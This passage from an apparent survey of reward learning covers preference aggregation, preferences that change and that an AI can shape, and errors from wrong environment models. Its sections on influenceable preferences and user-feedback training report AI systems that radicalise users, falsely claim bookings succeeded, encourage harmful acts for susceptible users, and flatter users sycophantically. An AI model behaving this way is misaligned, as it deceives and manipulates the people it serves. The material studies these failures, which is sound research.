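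In experiments with simulated preferences and real data on jokes, sushi and chatbot responses, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as embeddings became more detailed. Their total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. The increase beyond that level probably comes from how the rewards were fitted or restricted, because a perfectly fitted reward could ignore the extra information and copy the scores of one that uses a simpler embedding. The stronger result is that adding detail can't remove the error caused by a cycle.

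Nash learning, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024, avoids this error because it doesn't require a consistent ranking. It treats training as a game between two policies, in which each policy's score is the probability that an evaluator prefers its response to the other's. The goal is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the three-group example, that policy chooses each response a third of the time.

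However, it still follows the majority in the opening example if everyone always picks their favourite, because A beats B 60% of the time. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) object in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* that both a single reward and an average win rate hide how opinions are distributed. A response that some people love and others hate can have the same average as one that everybody finds acceptable. They propose a version of the game in which each policy also tries to avoid very poor outcomes. In their experiments, this improved safety without a significant drop in the average win rate.

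Other results favour a single reward. Dong and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF follows majority preferences if only one evaluator labels each comparison. They also cite a 2026 result by Hollender and Kraiczy, who changed the weights in the usual training objective so that the learned reward respects unanimous preferences, as well as majority preferences that form a consistent ranking. At least under these conditions, a single reward represents a group better than the Borda result suggests. But following the majority is a different aim from maximising average welfare, and in the opening example it means choosing A.

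If the system can tell which group a user belongs to, it can give each group its favourite instead of choosing between A and B. The average value would then be 0.6 + 4 = 4.6, more than any single response could produce. A college chatbot could ask about a student's income before deciding whether to mention the Pell Grant. This works less well for decisions that affect everyone, such as which dangerous requests a public chatbot should refuse, because the developer still has to decide how much weight to give each group's preferences.

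## Preferences that change, and that the system can change

One person's preferences can also conflict over time. Suppose Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse her requests for unhealthy food. Some weeks later, she tells it to ignore that rule and order a burger. The assistant must either override what she wants now or break the rule she asked it to enforce.

This example comes from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024), which adds the difficulty that the assistant can affect what Alice will want later. If its developers train it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than nagging her to eat well. Alice would end up truly satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

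### One person with several reward functions

Carroll and colleagues describe such cases with a dynamic-reward MDP. This is an MDP with one addition, the person's cognitive state θ, which covers anything that affects how they judge the system's behaviour, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function R_θ. The agent's actions can change both the world and the person, so the transition rule gives the probability of each combination of next state and next cognitive state:

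P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

A dynamic-reward MDP gives each step a separate reward for every cognitive state, including those the person isn't in at the time, whereas an ordinary MDP gives each step only one reward. A dynamic-reward MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal under all the reward functions the person could come to have. Someone then has to make a value judgement about which reward functions should count.

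In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original outlook.

| Reward for each action | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| By Bob's original preferences | 10 | −100 |
| By his preferences as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Bob originally never wants to see this content, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist, but as a conspiracy theorist he always wants to see it, even if he were to stop believing. No policy is best by both sets of preferences, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

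A recommender system that learns from clicks effectively scores each step by the preferences Bob has at that moment. Carroll and colleagues call this objective real-time reward:

real-time return = Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ).

Here θₜ is Bob's cognitive state at step t. The first showing scores −100 because Bob still has his original preferences, but every later showing scores 100.

| Number of steps | Total if the system does nothing | Total if it always shows conspiracy theories |
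|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Over more than two steps, the best policy is always to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The system gets a high score by making him easier to satisfy, even though its estimate of what he wants is correct at every moment.

### Locking in the starting point

An obvious fix is to judge every step by the preferences Bob had at the start. Developers do something similar when they learn a reward model once and then train an agent on it. A related proposal for avoiding reward tampering is to have the agent judge its plans with its current reward function. If Bob starts with his original preferences, the fix works, and the system leaves him alone.

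But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the best policy is to keep him one. If he happens to lose interest, the system will draw him back in, because it is still optimizing for the preferences it learned at the start. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning the reward periodically may not help, since Bob will have been watching conspiracy videos all along and will ask for more of them.

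A system that always judges outcomes by a person's initial preferences may still change those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he does nothing about it. An assistant could motivate him, but once he lived as a poet, he would dislike it and score each further step at −10. An assistant that maximises reward by Derek's initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, although doing so replaces those preferences. By his new preferences, the result could be arbitrarily bad.

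### Eight ways to choose whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that differ in which preferences they use to evaluate each step. They measure influence against a policy of inaction, under which the person changes only as they would have anyway. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal under it makes the person's reward function develop differently than it would under inaction. This definition includes side effects like the change in Derek.

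The table shows the best policy for Bob if he starts with his original preferences and for Derek if he starts out ambitious. It assumes a horizon of at least three steps, except for myopic reward, where the horizon is always one step.

| Objective | Preferences that judge each step | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Those at the start | Do nothing | Influence |
| Final reward | Those at the end | Influence | Influence until the last step |
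| Privileged reward | One set that the designer picks | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| Real-time reward | Those at that step | Influence | Do nothing |
| Myopic reward | Those at that step, ignoring the future | Do nothing | Influence |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had at that step under inaction | Do nothing | Influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those at that step, if they develop as they would under inaction | Do nothing | Do nothing |
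| ParetoUD | All that the person could come to have | Do nothing | Do nothing |

Initial, final and privileged reward each evaluate the whole run by a single set of preferences. The case for final reward is that people often understand an experience better afterwards. Carroll and colleagues compare it to standard RLHF, in which evaluators judge a response after reading it. But final reward ignores the person's earlier preferences, so the system has an incentive to influence Bob even in a one-step run. Privileged reward works if the designer picks the right preferences, but picking them requires the same difficult value judgement the designer faced at the start.

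Real-time reward and myopic reward both use the preferences the person has at each step. A myopic system leaves the original Bob alone because it ignores the later gains. But it would still show conspiracy theories to a Bob who already believed them, and it would still push Derek into poetry.

The remaining three objectives use the system's inaction as a benchmark. Natural shifts reward lets people change their minds on their own, which avoids lock-in. It fails for Derek because he would have stayed ambitious if left alone. Constrained real-time reward forbids any change to how a person's preferences would naturally develop, so it also rules out the changes people seek from a teacher or therapist.

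ParetoUD, short for Pareto-unambiguous desirability, lets a system influence a person if its policy does at least as well as inaction under every reward function the person has or could come to have. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that can't be improved under one of these reward functions without doing worse under another. Suppose Taylor is stuck choosing between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Every possible Taylor prefers either career to staying stuck, so the system may encourage one of them. For Bob, a single showing would score 110 lower than doing nothing under his original reward function, so only inaction passes. In four of the five main examples in the paper, ParetoUD leads to the default action.

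There may be no better formula. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. Her numbers are the same as Bob's. When tired, she scores a nudge at −100, and when energised, she scores it at 100, even for times when she is tired. Many people would approve of nudging Diana but not of radicalising Bob, yet any objective that uses only the numbers in the model must treat the two alike. Carroll and colleagues partly accept the objection that the model leaves out whatever makes the cases different, but they doubt that designers could elicit everything relevant from people as rewards.

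Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that ParetoUD makes alignment trivial, because inaction always passes its test. They regard influence on preferences as unavoidable and often good, and try to limit it. They describe preferences in layers, from short-term wants through goals and identity to values. The system improves the person's estimated well-being within several constraints. One caps the total conflict between the layers over time, and another caps how dissatisfied the person would be looking back at the end.

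These constraints could distinguish Diana's case from Bob's if exercise fits her long-term goals and conspiracy theories conflict with his values. But judging a change by whether the person endorses it in hindsight has the same weakness as using the final reward, since Bob would endorse his conversion once it had happened. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation, which would have to rule out that case. Their framework is a sketch, and designers would still have to decide how to measure each kind of harm and how much to allow.

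### How far ahead the system plans

Researchers have proposed making systems short-sighted so that they have less reason to influence people. Carroll and colleagues find that this helps in two ways. A system that plans five steps ahead can't learn a form of influence that takes ten. A short horizon also leaves less time to make up for the reward lost at the start, which is why influencing Bob doesn't increase total reward over two steps.

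The second point can be proved more generally for deterministic environments with two cognitive states, where the person cannot return from the second state to the first. If the person's long-run average real-time reward can be higher after influence than without it, every optimal policy influences the person once the horizon is long enough.

But a short horizon can also hide the harm that influence does. Suppose a news app earns 2 a day by showing proper news to a reader who trusts it. Clickbait earns 3 but destroys that trust, after which anything earns only 1 the next day. An app that plans one day ahead picks clickbait. An app that plans two days ahead starts with proper news, because news followed by clickbait earns 2 + 3 = 5, while starting with clickbait earns at most 3 + 1 = 4. If it makes a new two-day plan every morning, it shows proper news every day, because it always replaces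 the plan before the day set for clickbait. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this problem.

However, lengthening the horizon to discourage clickbait could give the system an incentive to get users addicted. A given kind of influence may not even have a single threshold horizon. In one constructed example, the incentive for influence is absent at horizons of two to five steps, present at six to 15, and absent again at 16.

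It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is planning. For example, a recommender might always pick the video with the highest predicted watch time for the rest of the session. It evaluates only the next choice, but the prediction depends on what it will recommend later. If developers repeatedly deploy it and retrain it on the results, and its predictions become accurate enough, its choices approach those of a system that plans for the whole session.

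### Does it help to put preferences in the state?

A natural objection is that modeling Bob requires no new kind of model. An MDP's state can contain anything relevant, so we could add his cognitive state θ to it and use a single reward function R(s, θ, a).

Carroll and colleagues reply that we would still have to decide what this function gives for showing conspiracy theories to the original Bob. If it gives −100, the score under his preferences at the time, the objective is real-time reward again, and the best policy still converts him. Any other number reflects a decision about whose judgement counts, which the larger state doesn't help us make. The objection is mathematically correct, since they prove that an ordinary MDP can express any objective once someone has chosen it, if necessary by storing the whole history in the state and giving all the reward at the end.

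A bolder response is to defend real-time reward by arguing that if Bob really gains 100 from every step as a conspiracy theorist, perhaps the system should make him one. But this adds up the scores of Bob's different selves as if they used the same units, which is as doubtful as comparing units between people. It also invites exaggeration, since the original Bob could prevent his conversion by scoring it at −10,000, and the converted Bob could respond with a higher score.

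Real-time reward can even override preferences on which all the selves agree:

| Reward for each action | Do nothing | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| By the original preferences | 5 | 0 |
| By the influenced preferences | 25 | 20 |

Doing nothing scores 5 points more than influencing under both reward functions, so it is optimal under both, and the case isn't normatively ambiguous. But over three steps, doing nothing earns a real-time reward of 15, while influencing twice and then doing nothing earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because the influenced self gives higher scores to everything.

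### What happens when models train on user ratings

The examples so far show that a perfect optimiser would influence people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, made an early test of whether ordinary training finds such strategies. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users whom other language models simulated. There were four settings:

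- **Therapy:** users who wanted to do something harmful gave good ratings for support. The model learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence.
- **Bookings:** the booking tool failed, but users couldn't see this and disliked hearing about errors. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip.
- **Advice:** users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who did had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards. The model learned to leave out the risks.
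- **Politics:** users liked agreement. The model learned to endorse even extreme views.

Only the advice setting closely resembles Bob's case, because there the model had to change what the user did before it could collect the reward. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the feedback in this setting was unrealistic. The booking failure depended on users' false beliefs, and in the therapy and politics settings the model flattered users by endorsing wishes and opinions they already had.

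In the best-known result, only 2% of therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement, and the model learned to identify them from their background information and gave it only to them. The descriptions in the main experiment implied that these users were gullible or dependent, but the result held without that cue. The model scored about the same as before training on standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them inappropriately).

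The safeguards worked only in part. Mixing in standard safety data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on the safety tests. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations usually helped more. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead. No real users took part, and the conversations had only one or two rated steps. Training over up to ten steps was too unstable to show whether longer horizons make influence worse.

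A deployed model developed a milder problem the following year. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, led it to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

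The new model did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and users in a small trial liked it. But a trial that measures how much users like a model is poorly suited to detecting one that pleases them too much. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. It began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release.

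In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Carroll and colleagues' analysis suggests that this change would discourage flattery that users come to regret, but not influence that leaves them satisfied, and could even strengthen the incentive for such influence.

OpenAI didn't isolate the effect of the ratings, and later evidence points to several causes of sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three sets of human comparisons. People preferred the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one in all three, by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, where paid workers played the part of users, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where real users vote, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which samples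 people from five countries. This preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, for example because the user was right.

This weakens the simple explanation that people reward flattery and models learn to flatter. But for mistaken claims about morality or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment, so the gap depends a lot on who gives the ratings and what they are asked to judge.

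Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found other sources of inappropriate agreement. They trained a small model with an automated judge whose instructions either emphasised or played down values such as empathy and social harmony. Emphasising these values raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 3 points compared with playing them down. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised the rate by about 7 points without further training.

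All this evidence shows models adapting to people, but none of it measures whether people's preferences changed in response. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) looks at beliefs rather than preferences, and shows in simulations that a chatbot can draw even a user who suspects sycophancy into delusion. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomised study in which people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 US election became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. This suggests that such platforms shape attitudes, but the study doesn't show how much of the effect came from an algorithm optimising engagement.

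### Users who try to steer the system

People can also try to change what a system does. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) considers a user who opens a music service to hear calm music while working, but who also likes a singer whose songs are engaging and distracting. In Shirali's model, a deliberate part of the mind decides whether to accept a recommendation, and an impulsive part decides how long to keep listening. The service maximises listening time, so it may infer that the user wants to hear the singer.

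Suppose the singer's songs keep the user listening for 10 minutes on average, and calm music for 4 minutes. If the user always accepts both, the service gains more by recommending the singer. To make calm music the better recommendation, the user has to accept the singer less than 40% of the time, since 0.4 × 10 = 4. Each refusal means giving up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later. Changing the recommendations is even harder if many other users really want the singer, because the service has to learn that this user is different.

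Shirali proves that users who plan further ahead than a critical horizon can steer the service towards their interests, while the rest end up serving its objective. This horizon can be long, but a signal that takes users a little effort can shorten it considerably. For example, they could press a button that does nothing except show that they care enough to press it.

The analysis assumes that the user's interests stay fixed during a session and that the service responds optimally to users' strategies. It therefore covers behaviour that misrepresents a user's interests, but not changes in those interests. If the service were also changing the user's tastes, the user might stop wanting to steer it before the effort brought any benefit.

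### Learning from someone whose preferences drift

Skalse lists changing preferences as an open problem for IRL, and asks whether the standard methods would give reasonable results or nonsense. Suppose that a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 values tea at 1 more than coffee for a year, then at 1 less for the next year. They pick tea 73% of the time in the first year and 27% in the second, or 50% overall. A learner that fits one reward to both years will infer that they are indifferent, even though they preferred one of the drinks in each year.

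A learner that assumes one fixed reward can also draw stranger conclusions when people change their minds. Suppose someone pays for a tattoo and later pays to have it removed. They end up where they started, with less money, so the learner might infer that they enjoy the clinic visits themselves.

Using only recent behaviour would reduce such errors but leave the learner with less evidence. It also wouldn't show why the behaviour changed. A viewer who moves from comedies to thrillers may have acquired a new taste or discovered one they always had, and their choices could look the same in either case. The difference matters if the recommendations caused the change.

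Carroll and colleagues suggest learning from many people at once. The learner would group people who are in the same cognitive state, fit a reward function to each group, and estimate how people move between states. This requires the learner to observe cognitive states, and it assumes that people in the same state share a reward function and tend to change in the same ways.

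## Learning a reward with a wrong model of the environment

A reward learner may be unable to observe other things besides a person's state of mind. For example, a tutoring program can record what a student types, but not whether the student has understood the lesson. If people want the program to produce understanding, the learner has to estimate which lessons did so before it can interpret a comparison between them. That estimate depends on a model of the environment, and a model fitted to data will be at least slightly wrong.

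*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) traces how errors in the model of the environment lead to errors in the learned reward. Lang and colleagues studied the reverse form of partial observability, in which the agent sees everything but the evaluator doesn't.

### From the model to the reward

Zolnouri and Cayci model the environment as a partially observable MDP (POMDP). Its state changes as in an ordinary MDP, but the learner sees only observations, whose probabilities depend on the state. The learner uses the observations and actions so far to calculate a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. At each step, it uses the transition rule to predict how the state has changed, then uses Bayes' rule to shift probability towards the states that make the new observation likely.

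A reward model needs more than the latest observation. A student who types "got it" after solving three exercises has probably understood, while one who types it after failing three may just want to stop. If the model's only input is the last message, it has to give both students the same score.

Suppose a student has a 40% chance of already understanding a topic, and an explanation works for half of those who don't. After the explanation, the chance of understanding is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. Students who understand type "got it" 90% of the time and otherwise ask a question. Students who are lost still type "got it" 60% of the time, out of politeness, but the reward learner assumes they do so 10% of the time. After a "got it", the correct chance that the student understands is 0.7 × 0.9/(0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6), or 0.78. The reward learner uses 0.1 instead of 0.6 and gets 0.95.

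| | Correct model | Learner's model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of understanding after "got it" | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Chance of understanding after a question | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Difference between the two lessons | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Value of understanding inferred from the same choices | 4 | 2.2 |

The last row assumes that the true value of understanding is 4, and that the evaluator is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and judges both lessons by the correct chances. The log-odds of preferring the "got it" lesson are then 4 × 0.41, or about 1.64, so the evaluator picks it 84% of the time. The learner divides 1.64 by 0.75 and infers that understanding is worth 2.2. More comparisons would measure the 84% more precisely but would not correct the inferred value.

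This error changes what the program does. Suppose the learner correctly counts the time for a second explanation as a loss of 1 to the student. After a question, a second explanation would raise the chance of understanding by 0.32, which is worth 1.26, so the program should give it. The learner calculates a benefit of only 0.87, so the program moves on.

### A bound for each stage

Zolnouri and Cayci bound the error at each of these stages. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that a few unknown parameters determine its transition and observation probabilities, and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

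The first bound covers the belief. They measure its error by the total variation distance, the largest amount by which two beliefs disagree about the probability of any event. In the example, this is 0.18 after a "got it". After t steps,

average belief error ≤ c × (1 − αᵗ)/(1 − α), where α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ).

Here c is the error that the wrong model adds at each step, and it is proportional to the errors in the model's parameters. κ_P and κ_Φ measure overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. κ_P is the smallest overlap between the next-state probability distributions of any two states under the same action. κ_Φ is the smallest overlap between the observation probability distributions of any two states.

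If α is below 1, old errors fade quickly enough that the total error never exceeds c/(1 − α). This limit is 2c for α = 0.5 and 20c for α = 0.95. If α is 1 or more, the belief is not guaranteed to stay near the correct one.

The condition on α is hard to meet. With κ_Φ = 0.5, κ_P has to be above 0.6, so each state can depend only weakly on the one before it. Most environments in which actions have predictable effects would fail this condition, and Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that it can be too conservative when transitions are nearly deterministic. It is easiest to meet when observations reveal little, because an informative observation shifts the belief sharply and can magnify an existing error. In the tutoring example, the correct model has an α of 0.95. But the smallest overlaps have to be taken over every model the learner might end up with, and including the learner's wrong model raises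 α to 1.7.

The second bound limits the error in the difference between two trajectories' features. The learner computes a trajectory's features by averaging over its belief at each step and adding up the results. If each step's feature vector has length at most B, each trajectory has T steps and the average belief error is ε, this error is at most 4TBε.

The last bound covers the reward. Leaving out constants and logarithms,

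error in the reward ≤ √d/(ρ√N) + TBε/√ζ + r√ζ.

N is the number of comparisons, d is the number of features and r is the maximum size of the reward weights. The small constant ζ keeps the analysis well defined when the comparisons provide almost no information about some combination of features, and ρ measures how much the evaluator's choices still respond to a change in the reward.

The first term is statistical error, which shrinks as comparisons accumulate. The other two come from the belief error and the correction for thin data, and more comparisons don't reduce them. If ζ is roughly proportional to ε, as Zolnouri and Cayci recommend, both terms shrink with the square root of ε, so halving them requires cutting the belief error to a quarter. Once N is well above 1/ε, again ignoring constants, improving the model of the environment reduces the error more than collecting more comparisons.

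Long trajectories make even the statistical term hard to control, because their returns can differ so much that an evaluator may almost never pick the worse one. With B = 0.1 and r = 1, ρ is 0.105 for trajectories of ten steps but only 0.000045 for trajectories of 50 steps. Keeping the statistical term the same at 50 steps would take about five million times as many comparisons.

The theorem also makes the strong assumption that the evaluator chooses as if they held the correct belief given the learner's observations. Suppose instead that the evaluator in the tutoring example can tell which students have understood. When both have, or neither has, the evaluator picks at random. Overall, they prefer the "got it" lesson 70% of the time rather than 84%. A learner with a perfect model of the environment would then infer that understanding is worth 2.0, even further from 4 than before.

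### What the experiments add

Zolnouri and Cayci tested the stages separately in simulation. When they ran the belief calculation with a slightly wrong model, its error rose at first, then levelled off at a value roughly proportional to the error in the model.

They then fitted the model itself from trajectories with hidden states, using a form of expectation-maximisation. This method alternates between estimating the hidden states and adjusting the model to fit those estimates. With 80,000 trajectories of 200 steps each, 20 rounds reduced the median error to 42% of its starting value. An idealised version with practically unlimited data reduced it to 29%. These results came from favourable conditions, because the researchers kept only environments that passed checks based on the theory and started the search near the right answer. Even so, the remaining error was considerable and would carry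 over into the later stages.

The last experiment added a fixed error, ranging from 0.05 to 0.30, directly to the beliefs instead of using the model. The environment had 20 states, the reward had five features and each trajectory had ten steps. The learner received between 10 and 50,000 comparisons. Over 100 trials, more comparisons reduced the error in the reward, and for a given number of comparisons, a larger belief error generally meant a larger error in the reward. This matches the theorem, which predicts that more comparisons reduce the statistical part of the error but not the part due to the fixed belief error.

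The bound is far too loose to predict how large that remaining part is. For a belief error of 0.05, the two terms that don't depend on N add up to about 8 with all constants included, but the error in this set-up can't exceed about 4. An upper bound also can't prove that any error has to remain. The tutoring example is better evidence of that, because more comparisons don't move the learner's estimate away from 2.2.

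No experiment ran all the stages together. The theory takes the recorded actions as given, so it doesn't cover an agent that acts on its mistaken beliefs and ends up in situations missing from the records. The last two bounds don't depend on where the beliefs come from, so a neural network that estimates the state directly from the history could replace the explicit model if someone can bound the network's average error.

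### A wrong transition rule or discount factor

A learner that observes the state perfectly can still be wrong about how the state changes. Suppose a driver chooses a narrow road that takes 10 minutes when it is clear and 40 when it is jammed, over a main road that always takes 20. The narrow road jams on 10% of days, so it takes 13 minutes on average. A learner whose model puts the chance of a jam at 50% will calculate an average of 25 minutes. It will then infer that the driver likes the narrow road for its own sake or doesn't mind being late.

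Skalse and Abate analysed such errors for IRL. Their first result is that, under almost any behavioural model, a learner is not guaranteed to recover exactly the right optimal policies if its transition rule or discount factor is even slightly wrong. The result for transition rules covers every behavioural model in which S′-redistribution leaves behaviour unchanged, and the result for discount factors covers every model in which potential shaping does. Both classes include optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy demonstrators.

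Skalse and Abate supposed in an earlier paper that a nearly correct discount factor or transition rule would lead to a nearly correct ranking of policies. Their later work proved that this isn't guaranteed. However small the error in either one, the learned reward may be at a STARC distance of 0.5 or more from the true reward, and at 0.5 the two rewards are already close to unrelated.

The discount factor shows why. Suppose the learner assumes 0.9 for a person whose discount factor is really 0.95, and finds a reward that fits the person's behaviour. Shaping this reward with a potential of 100 in one state gives another reward that fits equally well:

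1. Entering the state now earns an extra 0.9 × 100 = 90, and leaving it at the next step costs 100.
2. At a discount factor of 0.9, the cost of leaving is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90 at the time of entry. The two changes cancel, so the learner sees no difference between the rewards.
3. At the true discount factor of 0.95, the cost of leaving is worth 95 at the time of entry. Entering the state therefore carries a spurious reward of 90 − 95 = −5.

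An agent that plans with a discount factor of 0.95 will avoid the state unless passing through it is worth more than 5. If the potential were −10,000, the spurious reward would be 500, and the agent would seek out the state. Making the two discount factors closer doesn't remove the problem, because a larger potential can produce the same spurious reward. If the true factor were 0.901, a potential of 5,000 would again produce −5.

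A wrong transition model can also lead to a wrong learned reward through S′-redistribution, which changes the rewards for individual next states but keeps their average the same. Two rewards with the same average under the assumed transition probabilities can have very different averages under the true ones. A learned reward can fail in a new environment for the same reason, but here it fails in the original environment.

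These results describe the worst reward that fits the data, which a learner may have no reason to choose. Suppose a person with a discount factor of 0.95 is indifferent between 9.5 now and a reward at the next step, and the size of that reward is the only unknown. The true reward is 10, but a learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 will infer 10.6. The error is modest because the form of the reward rules out shaping. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards could avoid some of their negative results, but the restricted set must still contain the true reward, which isn't straightforward to ensure.

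One restriction they consider is that only a single transition earns a reward. They argue that the discount factor then doesn't affect which policies are optimal, so getting it wrong may do no harm. This is convincing when actions have deterministic effects, but less so when they carry risk. Suppose one route has a 50% chance of reaching the goal immediately and otherwise never reaches it, while another reliably gets there after ten steps. The first route is optimal with a discount factor of 0.9, and the second with 0.99.

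Designers can't easily avoid the problem by measuring the discount factor. Skalse and Abate point out that researchers often choose this factor somewhat arbitrarily, and that estimates of how people discount the future vary widely. Psychological studies also suggest that people discount hyperbolically, meaning that a reward loses value quickly over short delays and more slowly over long ones. A single discount factor can't describe this pattern. Whether a similar theorem holds for hyperbolic discounting is an open question.

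In 2021, Viano and colleagues proposed an IRL algorithm that aims to reduce the effect of a mismatched transition rule. Skalse and Abate cite it as an example of the methods the field needs. They also suggest combining demonstrations with other data and using training methods that allow for errors in the reward.

### Large state spaces

Much of this theory assumes a finite MDP, and hidden states alone are enough to violate that assumption. A POMDP with two states has infinitely many beliefs, because the probability of the first state can be any number from 0 to 1. If we treat these beliefs as the states of a new MDP, theorems about finite MDPs don't automatically apply to it.

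Computation also becomes a problem, because each belief update takes a number of operations proportional to the square of the number of hidden states. Processing 1,000 comparisons of ten-step trajectories takes about 8 million operations with 20 states, but 2 × 10¹⁶ with a million. Zolnouri and Cayci suggest exploiting structure, such as states with few possible successors or a state made up of nearly separate parts. A learner can also approximate its belief with a random sample of possible states. Designers of spoken dialogue systems have instead made the problem smaller by sorting what users say into a few types of statement and grouping user goals that the system has no reason to distinguish.

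Limited data is a separate problem. Theoretical work on IRL often tries to find the feasible set, which contains every reward under which the demonstrator's behaviour is optimal in every state. The demonstrator's action in a single unobserved state could therefore rule out a reward that fits its actions in all the others. The learner can observe the demonstrator in every state of a small MDP, but this is impractical with a million states and impossible with continuous states.

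A standard way to handle large state spaces in reinforcement learning is to assume a linear MDP, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of a limited number of known features. An agent can then apply what it learns in one state to others with similar features, so the amount of data it needs depends on the number of features rather than the number of states. But *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) shows that this assumption is not enough to estimate the feasible set efficiently.

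They restore efficient learning by combining the linear structure with an easier question. Instead of asking whether the demonstrator is exactly optimal under a reward r, they ask how much return the demonstrator loses under it:

loss under r = best possible return under r − demonstrator's return under r.

A reward is in the feasible set if this loss is zero, and nearly compatible with the behaviour if the loss is small. States that the demonstrator rarely visits have little effect on the demonstrator's return, so the learner no longer needs to observe every state. In a linear MDP, the amount of data needed to estimate the loss doesn't grow with the number of states. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) develops the idea into a framework for IRL.

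The loss depends on the scale of the reward. If the best policy earns 10 and the demonstrator earns 9, the loss is 1. Dividing every reward by 100 reduces the loss to 0.01 without changing the ranking of policies. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli therefore warn against comparing the losses of two rewards unless the rewards are on the same scale. A low loss also doesn't resolve partial identifiability, so the learner still needs another reason to choose between compatible rewards. Efficient learning also depends on having the right features, and for a task such as tutoring, finding them may take most of the effort.

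### Environments that contain other agents

Skalse and Abate derived their theorems for a single agent that sees the whole state, and they suggest extending them to partially observed and multi-agent environments. Zolnouri and Cayci's bounds are a step towards the partially observed case, although they concern comparisons rather than demonstrations. Extending the theorems to multi-agent environments raises a problem in decision theory.

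An obvious way to generalise the MDP is to let the next state and the reward depend on everything that has happened so far. This covers POMDPs, but Skalse points out that it still leaves out games. With this generalisation, there is always an optimal policy that never randomises, but in rock-paper-scissors, randomising is better than any fixed choice. An opponent who has studied a player's habits will beat anyone who always plays the same move, while a player who chooses each move a third of the time wins as often as they lose.

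Games also make preferences harder to infer. Suppose a learner watches two people play rock-paper-scissors, each choosing every move a third of the time, and treats one of them as a random part of the environment. No move is better than any other against random play, so the learner can't tell whether the other player is desperate to win or doesn't care at all. Either would explain the moves it sees.

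Skalse finds the natural response, adding other agents to the model, unsatisfying for two reasons. First, agents are made of simpler parts, so a general theory should be able to derive their behaviour from the behaviour of those parts. Second, the same difficulty can arise with no other agent present, in what philosophers call Newcomb-like problems, where the outcome depends on a prediction of what the agent will do.

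Skalse tentatively suggests that in all these cases, the agent's uncertainty about the outcome is correlated with its uncertainty about its own action. For example, the more likely a player is to choose rock, the more likely the opponent is to choose paper. A more general model could let the transition rule depend on the agent's probability of choosing each action, as well as on the action it takes. Bell, Linsefors, Oesterheld and Skalse explored reinforcement learning in such environments in 2021. Extending the theory of reward learning to these environments would mean working out again when two rewards are equivalent and how to measure the distance between them, because the existing answers assume that the transition rule doesn't depend on the agent's policy.

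## Rewards that cannot always be observed and mistakes that cannot be undone

A household robot that learns from its owner's reactions gets no feedback while the owner is at work. If it spills water at noon and the floor dries by evening, the owner may never react, but the spill was still a mistake. The robot has to earn high reward even when it cannot observe the reward, which is a different problem from having a broken sensor that shows it false rewards.

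### Paying to see a reward

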